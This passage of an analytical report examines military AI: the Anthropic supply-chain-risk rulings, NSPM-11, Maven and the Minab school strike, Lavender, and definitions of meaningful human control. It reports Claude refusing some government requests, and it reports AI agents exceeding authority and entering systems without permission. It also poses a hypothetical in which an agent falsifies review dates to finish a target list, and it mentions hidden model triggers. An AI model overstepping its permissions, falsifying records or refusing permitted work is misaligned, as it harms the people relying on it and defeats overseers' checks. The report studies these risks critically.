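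The courts disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had punished it for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to installed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal.

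On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a future Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. They accepted that Anthropic may have good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

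The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and stopping contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree to rehear the case.

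The two rulings are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because the laws differ and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The technical facts give little support to the fear of a remote off switch, but more to the fear of built-in refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Nobody suspected malice, but a refusal during a battle could be harmful even without it.

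Testing partly addresses this problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, with prompts that imitate real tasks, and an installed model does not change afterwards. They should therefore find ordinary refusals in advance, and can keep the old version if the new one is worse. They could miss a rare hidden trigger like the striped tank, but this is true of any supplier's model, so it is a reason to test all of them more thoroughly rather than exclude one.

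A supplier's limits on use can also be informative. Anthropic was in effect telling a customer that autonomous warfare lay outside Claude's operating envelope. Oerlikon reportedly gave a similar warning about the gun at Lohatla. A maker may be too cautious or have political reasons for a limit, and the armed forces are responsible for the outcome. But they would be unwise to discourage makers from saying what their products cannot do.

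### The terms of NSPM-11

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, the White House turned the Pentagon's worry into general policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can do any of these things to an AI system on which their personnel depend:

- prevent its use
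- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

Agencies may use contract clauses "or other means" to achieve this. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

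The wording leaves open whether a limit in a contract counts as a way to "prevent use". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that wish to restrict how the government uses their products, though the memorandum does not say so outright. On a narrower reading, a company could still refuse to sell software for a particular purpose, as long as it kept no power over software it had already sold.

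The case for the rule is strongest for weapons. If the maker of a close-in gun could switch it off from an office, the crew would be in danger, and an enemy who broke into that office could switch it off too. However, if a supplier needs approval for every material change, urgent corrections will also have to wait, and a recognition model will be out of date more of the time.

A contract clause also cannot make a company develop the next version, or make a foreign factory ship batteries. The White House tries to solve the first problem by having agencies buy advanced models from several suppliers, and it criticises earlier governments for depending on single vendors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the whole approach as a way to gain leverage over companies whose models the government cannot match. Buying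 from several suppliers gives the government that leverage only if agencies can switch models without rebuilding everything around them.

### Dependence as a limit on harm

A narrow autonomous weapon cannot refuel itself, make ammunition or replace a broken pump. One argument for treating this dependence as a safeguard is that a weapon that starts attacking the wrong targets will soon stop, and that people can end a malfunction across a whole fleet by withholding supplies.

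The argument is correct for long campaigns. A drone with an hour of battery life cannot attack people for a week unless somebody keeps recharging it. This limit doesn't depend on the software, so it applies even if nobody understands the fault.

But a weapon can do most of its harm before a lack of parts or maintenance stops it. One that fires its six missiles at two a minute is empty after three minutes. If it averages 50 hours between failures, the chance of a breakdown in that time is about 0.1%. Only the ammunition limits the damage, and six missiles are enough to shoot down several airliners. Dependence on maintenance limits mines even less, because they need no fuel or repair and can kill years after a war has ended.

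Withholding supplies also requires someone to notice the fault. Crews reload a weapon because they believe it is working, and a Patriot that has just destroyed a target it misclassified as a missile appears to have worked well. Software suppliers have the same problem. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it could not have noticed a wrong attack even if it had been able to stop one.

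Automated logistics could weaken the limit further. Steckler writes that US forces already use AI to help people process logistics data. If such software ordered new missiles whenever a battery ran low, it would keep resupplying a battery that was firing at false targets, treating the malfunction as high demand. People still drive most of the lorries and load the launchers, which gives them a chance to ask why one battery needs so many missiles. They would lose some of that chance if machines also did the delivery and loading.

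Dependence on suppliers is also dangerous because a shortage of batteries, for example, grounds a weapon that a crew urgently needs as well as a runaway one. Armed forces will therefore try to reduce this dependence with larger stocks, domestic factories and contracts like those in NSPM-11, but each of these also lets a faulty weapon run for longer. A limit on ammunition or running time that designers set in advance is a better safeguard than a shortage, because it can take effect in the weapon's first few minutes of operation and does not depend on a supplier having problems.

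## Use beyond the designed function in command networks

A close-in gun takes its targets from its own radar, so its makers can test the two together. Many other weapons take their targets from a command network, the linked computers, databases and radios that armed forces use to share information and pass on orders. The makers of such a weapon may have tested only a small part of what determines where it strikes.

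Use beyond the designed function means using a weapon in a way its makers did not design and test it for. This can happen in three main ways.

Commanders may give the weapon a new task, as the US Army did when it used the Patriot, which was designed to shoot down aircraft, against Scud missiles. The weapon can do a new task well if engineers make the necessary changes. When the Army put the Phalanx on land in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells, it switched to rounds that destroy themselves in the air, because rounds that missed would otherwise have fallen on people near the base.

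A network may also give a weapon inputs that nobody tested it with. Suppose engineers designed a ship's missile system around the ship's own radar, and the navy then connects it to another ship's radar, whose reports arrive four seconds late. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second has moved a kilometre by then. Although both radars are accurate, the missile system may match one aircraft's identity to another's position.

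Finally, another system may give the weapon orders that a person used to give. If software replaces an officer who chose the search area, the weapon receives the same kind of message as before. But the officer may have checked for things that no specification mentions, such as a school beside the road.

All three cause trouble mainly where one person or system passes something to another. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose examining every handoff between people and machines while a system is still being designed. At each handoff, engineers ask whether people will use the output as the designer intended, and whether the machine passes on how uncertain its information is. They then trace the causes and effects of each possible failure. The paper illustrates the method only with a hypothetical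 program that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers, so its value for weapons is unproven.

### A loitering munition and an old record

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition that recognises armoured vehicles. In trials, an operator finds an enemy column on fresh drone video and draws a box around it on a map. The munition searches the box and dives into an armoured vehicle. A typical box contains 40 armoured vehicles and ten other vehicles. If the recogniser flags 95% of the armoured vehicles and 1% of the others, it produces on average 38 correct alarms and 0.1 false ones per box, so over 99% of its alarms are correct.

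The army then connects the munition to a decision-support system that draws the boxes itself, using a database of enemy sites. It also adds lorries to the target types, because the enemy uses them to carry ammunition, and the recogniser does equally well in a trial with lorries. An attack now goes like this:

1. Three years ago, an analyst correctly recorded a site as a depot for armoured vehicles and army lorries. The enemy has since moved out, and the site is now a vegetable market.
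2. The decision-support system ranks the recorded sites by military importance, as its programmers intended, and puts the depot near the top of a list of 80.
3. An officer checks that each entry is a permitted kind of target and approves the list.
4. The network sends the munition a box and two target types in the correct format.
5. The munition finds 60 lorries in the box, correctly recognises one as a lorry and attacks it.

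Every component has met its specification. The recogniser is as accurate as it was in the trials, but all the lorries belong to farmers and traders, so the share of its alarms that point to a legitimate target has dropped from over 99% to zero. An assumption broke at each join:

| Join | Assumption | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Database to decision-support system | The record describes the site today | It describes the site three years ago |
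| Decision-support system to officer | Someone has recently checked a site that ranks so high | The rank measures only importance |
| Officer to munition | Whoever approved the area has looked at it | The officer has read one line of a list |
| Target type to munition | Vehicles of this type in the area are military | Civilians drive lorries too |

The last assumption was fairly safe in the original trials because civilians rarely use tanks. The army removed that protection when it added lorries, which civilians often use, although the change looked like a minor update to the recogniser.

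If the software passes on only a position and a target type, the age of the record is lost at the first connection between systems. If the officer had seen the date, he could at least have asked for a new picture. Retraining the recogniser would not help, because its output was correct.

Whether an outdated list of enemy sites counts as a failure of the database depends on what the army ordered. If the specification requires a review of every site every six months, the database did not meet it. If nobody wrote such a requirement, each supplier can show that it delivered what the army asked for, and nobody was responsible for how the products worked together.

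### Maven and the pace of the war in Iran

The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and officers use it to choose targets and coordinate operations. For most of its history its AI was mainly image recognition, but it now also includes large language models such as Claude.

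Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Processing 5,000 targets a day for 38 days would give 190,000, nearly 15 for every target that US forces hit, so the official's figure is probably a maximum or includes many sites examined and rejected. None of the figures measures how many targets were correct. Steckler compares them to the sortie counts of the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of success.

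The pace still matters, because a longer list contains more old records. If 2% of the sites on a list have become civilian, a list of 100 contains two of them and a list of 1,000 contains 20. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site with recent images, 21 analysts could check 1,000 sites in an eight-hour day. That is a modest number of people for a force that can attack 1,000 targets in a day. Careful checking is possible in a fast campaign if commanders assign people to it and start early enough.

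### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Researchers identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A Tomahawk flies to a place that people have chosen, so this was not an accident with an autonomous weapon. But the command network that passed on the wrong location could also send it to a weapon that searches for its own targets.

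The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the building. The US military still listed the site as a Guard facility.

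An American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. It then passed through the rest of the "kill chain", the series of steps from identifying a target to attacking it, in which analysts, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part. Staff in earlier wars had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

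Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, for reasons that remain unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If that happened here, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had ordered or built.

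Staff cuts had weakened another check. Defence Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these units reviewed the school, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. A review might not have caught the error.

Two other accounts complicate this explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". In their account, the main failure was a decision rather than a missing connection. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior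 Iranian commander was at the site and had not verified it properly. That intelligence would be separate from the old database entry, although planners may have relied on both. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The US government says that it does not target civilians.

None of these accounts shows that AI decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep final authority over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in this case too, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but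 this is his own assessment. Public reports do not make clear whether an AI model raised the school's place on the list or Maven merely passed on an entry that planners would have chosen anyway. They also do not show how long anyone looked at the entry before approving it.

The Pentagon's inquiry may have answers, but Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publishing its findings until after the November elections. The causes were still not public on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic.

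Outdated records can cause such an attack without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases used to check targets still listed the embassy at its previous address. Maven may therefore have contributed less to the original mistake at Minab than to how quickly it passed through the reviews and how confident staff were that someone or something had checked the target.

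### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used two systems with a similar role in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the magazine +972 that Lavender rates how likely individuals are to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

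According to these officers, Lavender was at first only an aid to analysts. About two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Officers now treated Lavender's output almost as an order, though the software had not changed. If the sample was representative, Lavender had wrongly marked some 3,700 of the 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

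The officers also described information going out of date within hours, before a strike took place. Another program alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his home, but the bomb sometimes fell much later, when he had left but his family was still inside.

The army rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. But a 20-second examination could still satisfy the army's rule. The army has not published the times at which officers opened and approved each file, which would show how they applied the rule.

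### The April 2026 doctrine and the network of agents

The Pentagon plans to give AI a larger part in such networks. In April 2026, it added a chapter on the future to its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces attack. According to Bloomberg's report on NDTV, the chapter describes AI initiating actions under human monitoring, shortening the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, and filling gaps in intelligence.

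The document also warns forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for what they attack. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It says more about preventing civilian harm than the previous version, though it isn't known whether this reflects the war in Iran.

In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting and managing battles. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as an "interoperable network of AI agents". An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by searching databases, running other programs and writing up the result. Stanley said the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Another official said a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that does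 not specify which decisions are critical.

The assurance and the doctrine may both be accurate, since one describes present practice and the other a possible future. But the assurance means less than it appears to, because by the available accounts people also made the decisions at Minab. If one agent finds a site, another checks it and a third writes the summary, an officer who approves the attack is judging the summary. He can catch a mistake only if the summary includes the evidence, such as the date of the last picture, or if he has time to look elsewhere.

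### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026, general-purpose AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, in tests and in real incidents. Some entered computer systems without permission.

A narrow weapon will not necessarily do the same. A close-in gun that compares speeds and heights with a few fixed rules cannot plan or look for a way around an instruction. The incidents also do not show how often an agent would overstep in a military network, because researchers often design tests to provoke such behaviour, and armed forces can restrict an agent's access much more tightly than many companies do.

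They do imply that an instruction is a weak barrier between an agent and a weapon. If the agent's account can send a search area to a loitering munition, the munition will treat the message as valid whether or not anyone authorised the agent to send it. The munition can still only search for vehicles and dive into them, but its narrow function does not limit where the agent sends it. Requiring a launch code that only a person holds, entered on equipment that the agent cannot reach, is a stronger barrier than instructing the agent to ask first.

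An agent could also cause a wrong attack without sending any order. Suppose an officer tells an agent to have a list of 200 reviewed targets ready by 6 a.m. At 5 a.m., 40 of the sites still lack a recent review. The agent has permission to edit the database, so it completes the list by changing their old review dates to recent ones. The officer sees 200 reviewed targets and approves them, and the weapons attack. A person was in the loop, and requiring a launch code would not have prevented the attack. Permission to change records can therefore be as dangerous as permission to send orders.

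### Whether more connections reduce error

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hope for more connection and more AI, because software could compare each target with other sources. An automatic check against a public site such as Google Maps could flag a possible school for a person to review. Under the April doctrine, AI is also expected to compare data from several platforms to confirm that the data is accurate.

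There is good evidence for this view. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown partly blamed the Patriot crew's isolation. At Minab, the analyst's warning was in a system with no link to the main database. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The person did not say how many anomalies it has found or how many errors it misses.

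As with a second recogniser, the benefit depends on whether the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose 20 sites on a list of 1,000 have become civilian. A second source reveals 90% of these but also raises a false alarm about 5% of the other 980, and a person then judges every flagged site correctly.

| Second source | Civilian sites flagged | Other sites flagged | Civilian sites left on the list |
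|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent of the database | 18 | 49 | 2 |
| Shares half of the database's errors | 9 | 49 | 11 |
| Copied from the database | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An independent source reduces the number of sites people have to review from 1,000 to 67, which at ten minutes each cuts the work from about 167 hours to 11. If the source is copied, the check finds no errors and every target appears to have been confirmed twice. Something similar may have happened before the F/A-18 shootdown, when two Patriot batteries reported a missile that did not exist. Public maps are more independent of military databases, but they are incomplete in some places, and an enemy could mark an ammunition store as a school.

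Even a good check may not reduce the number of wrong attacks if commanders use the time it saves to attack more targets. In the example, 100 unchecked sites contain two civilian ones on average, the same number as 1,000 sites that have passed an independent check. If commanders attacked 5,000 checked sites, ten would be civilian on average. However, a war may require the same number of strikes with or without the check, in which case the check does save lives. Staff who know that software checks for errors may also stop looking for them, which is a form of automation bias.

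The experts' argument is strongest for connections that can only hold a target back. If one of these connections supplies a wrong map or analyst's note, a review takes longer or an enemy site escapes attack. A connection that can add targets to the list, or send them directly to a weapon, also passes errors in its data to the weapon. At Minab, a link to the analyst's note could have stopped the strike, but the working link was the one that brought the old record into Maven.

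## What human control means

Most governments and campaigners agree that human control over weapons matters, but they disagree about how much a person has to know, whether that person must be able to step in, and whether one decision can cover many attacks. US officials insist that people decide what American forces attack. This could be true even if the officer who approved the school at Minab as a target never saw a recent picture of it.

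### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and used it in 2013 to criticise British policy. A minister had promised that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that attacks them by itself, and considered that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. It listed three minimum requirements:

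- **Information:** the operator and planners know the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why an object has come up as a target.
- **Action:** a person does something deliberate to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 (2016) added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and that people may need a way to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. Pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not count as control.

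How predictable a weapon is depends on where it is used as well as on the weapon itself. In equally complex surroundings, a commander has less control over a weapon that covers a larger area or runs for longer, because more can happen that the commander did not expect. But a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that people often drop the last three words. They may then misunderstand each other, because some mean control over a weapon system in general and others mean control over its selection of targets.

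People also want control for different reasons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, lists human dignity, compliance with the law and accountability. Dignity is a reason to object to machines killing people even if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, but the other two reasons still apply if the gun might hit an airliner.

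### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who switches on a gun for a good reason, in a suitable place, may therefore have exercised enough judgment without approving any of its shots.

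The argument for "appropriate" is that no single level of human involvement suits both a gun with three seconds to fire and a drone that can circle for an hour. The objection is that a commander, or the department, can call almost any level appropriate. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is more general and less tied to context, but concedes that either word is vague until somebody specifies what the human must know and do.

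The difference between the nouns "judgment" and "control" matters more. A captain can exercise excellent judgment in launching a weapon that nobody can then influence, but whether he still has control depends on how predictable the weapon is. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in emergencies, hides this difference by treating the two phrases as one concept. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to a wording with both nouns, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

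### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed philosophical account. It adapts a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. According to that theory, people are responsible only if they are able to respond to reasons and they accept the way they make decisions as their own. A person acting under a phobia fails to respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts on someone else's reasons. The paper turns these ideas into two conditions for a weapon and the people around it.

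The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is how the system would behave if the facts were different. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must hold fire when children are present and must not detect children where there are none. One example of a failure is a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures but relied on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

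A good record therefore does not prove tracking. A ship's gun that has only shot down missiles may be responding to speed and course, which happen to indicate a missile in its usual waters. People can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and a navy could similarly keep friendly aircraft away from the gun.

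The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and realises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. That person need not be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink before driving.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. The Patriot in 2003 came close to this situation, because nobody had taught its crews about a known fault.

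An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to kill civilians is in control of it, which is why he is guilty.

The account does not specify whose reasons count. A drone might follow its pilot's instruction to hit a certain lorry and still defeat the commander's wider aim of sparing civilians. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such cases as good "proximal" but failed "distal" tracking. It also discusses the argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not only those they do have. Otherwise a gun near an airport would pass the tracking test if its captain did not care about airliners.

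### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose replacing control with command. Their model is "mission command", in which an officer explains a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and lets subordinates work out the details. They argue that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and gives the enemy a radio link to jam.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to consult him before any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves it when contact returns.

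Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably is for an ambulance, but it would be worrying for a weapon. If a drone may exceed its limits whenever it cannot reach anyone, the limits stop working just when nobody can intervene. Commanders could solve this by marking some limits as absolute, such as the edge of the search area, but that would reduce the initiative the proposal is meant to give the drone.

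The comparison with human subordinates is also imperfect, because a lieutenant, unlike an autonomous weapon, can question an order and face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and replace it with the commander's confidence in a tested system.

Their proposal fits narrow weapons poorly. They state that a robot with few possible actions in tightly limited situations, such as a close-in gun, would be of little use to a commander in this role because it could not interpret his intentions. They also define meaningful human control more strictly than its supporters usually do, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow control from a distance and through technology, so part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

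### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four situations. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not rulings by the people who proposed them.

| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate judgment | Tracking and tracing | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, open sea | Yes, during a short alert | Yes | Yes, if the airspace is clear and an officer understands the gun | Hardly applies |
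| Same gun near an airport | No | Depends on the threat | Tracking fails, tracing may not | No |
| Drone loses its link after a person has chosen the target | Yes, if the flight is short | Yes | Yes, if little can change on the way | Yes |
| Operator approves 100 recommendations an hour | No, unless the decisions are very simple | Formally yes | Doubtful | Depends on the commander's limits |

**The gun in open sea** is under good human control, although nobody approves its shots. The captain knows what it fires at, has chosen the place and time, and can switch it off. The main doubt under Article 36's definition is whether one decision to switch on the gun can cover several incoming missiles. It probably can during a single alert, but not during a month at sea.

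The gun near an airport is outside its operating envelope. Under the American wording, a captain who expects a missile within minutes might still judge automatic mode appropriate. Under Article 36's definition, the threat might justify the risk, but he would still lack control. If he knows that the gun may hit an airliner, responsibility traces clearly to him, even though the gun's behavior does not track his wish to spare the airliner.

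When a drone loses its link on its final approach, nobody can stop it, but a person chose its target moments earlier. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If an ambulance pulled up beside the target tank in that time, a pilot with a working link would break off the attack, but the drone would continue. An artillery shell can fly for longer than 18 seconds and nobody can recall it, so a test of human control that ruled out this drone would also rule out most artillery.

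The definitions differ on what the drone may do if it loses sight of the tank. Under Article 36's definition, it may not pick another tank, because a machine may not set its own military objective. Under mission command, attacking a second tank nearby could count as sensible initiative.

**The operator with 100 recommendations** has an hour to review them, or 36 seconds for each. Unlike the crew of the automatic gun, he is in the loop for every attack, but he may have much less control. If a proper check of each site takes ten minutes, finishing within the hour would take about 17 people. His approval satisfies the American directive's formal rule whether or not he understood the evidence. Wood and Rebera regard judgment as a resource that can run out. If they are right, he would exercise less judgment in his hundredth approval than in his first.

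The operator could still have enough control if the decisions were easy, for instance if each picture showed one missile launcher in an empty desert. Tracking depends more on whether the recommendations rest on current facts than on whether he pressed the button. Tracing requires somebody who understands the software's errors and accepts responsibility for them. If the operator assumes that analysts have checked each site, and they assume that he will, there may be no such person.

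### The responsibility gap

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps, and that armed forces should therefore not use them, runs roughly like this:

1. A person is to blame for a wrongful killing only if they intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
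2. An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill people in a way that no commander, operator or programmer intended or could have foreseen and prevented.
3. A weapon cannot bear blame.
4. Therefore nobody will be to blame for some of the wrongful killings.
5. Armed forces should not use weapons whose wrongful killings may be nobody's fault.

Hepworth and colleagues reject the conclusion that nobody is responsible. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because a weapon reaches the battlefield only after a series of human decisions. This argument is convincing for the captain near the airport, who could foresee the accident. It is weaker for a commander whose weapon relied on an opaque image recogniser that passed every trial and then failed because of an unknown flaw. He decided to launch the weapon, but his decision may have been reasonable.

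A commander can also foresee a risk without foreseeing a particular death. If a weapon attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements and he authorises 5,000, he should expect about five wrong attacks, and he can fairly be asked why he accepted that number.

States can be responsible when no individual is. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make a state liable for harm caused by its autonomous weapons because no individual had the necessary intent. The proposal accepts much of the argument that there is a responsibility gap for individuals, but it lets victims claim against the state. It does not identify a culprit, and a state may pay without finding out what went wrong.

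*Crisis Governance at the Joints* distinguishes gaps in blame, in moral and public explanations of what happened, and in "active responsibility", where nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. It also describes the opposite danger, a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the machine takes the blame for failures elsewhere. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, whom an Army board wanted to reprimand, may be an example.

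The last step in the argument is probably the weakest. Ordinary weapons also kill people by accident, as when a shell with a hidden defect falls short, and few people conclude that armies must give up artillery. The argument also has to show that autonomous weapons would make such deaths more common or easier to excuse. That is plausible for opaque weapons, but the published accidents with air defences do not show a gap in responsibility. People knew about several of the faults beforehand, so someone could be responsible for a death even if nobody was punished for it.

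*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes speaking instead of a "control gap" and concentrating on building systems with an acceptable level of risk. This is more useful to the people at risk, because their survival matters more to them than assigning blame.

### Control before the attack

Some legal scholars think the debate focuses too much on the moment of attack. Merel Ekelhof argues that armed forces exercise control throughout the targeting process, when they set objectives, choose targets and weapons, and decide where and when to use them. Mark Roorda goes further, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and argues that nobody needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders have followed a proper procedure such as NATO's. In his view, they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and they are clearly responsible if they use it elsewhere.

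The gun in open sea supports this view, because the captain's choice of place and time does more to protect airliners than a sailor with three seconds to react. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) makes the general point that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. The captain still controls whether his ship is defended and what the gun is likely to encounter, even though he does not control each burst.

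Other scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work from a distance, but doubt that a procedure guarantees it. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take over its software, how quickly staff could switch it off and how well its operators are trained. A general who follows the procedure without understanding these things does not have control.

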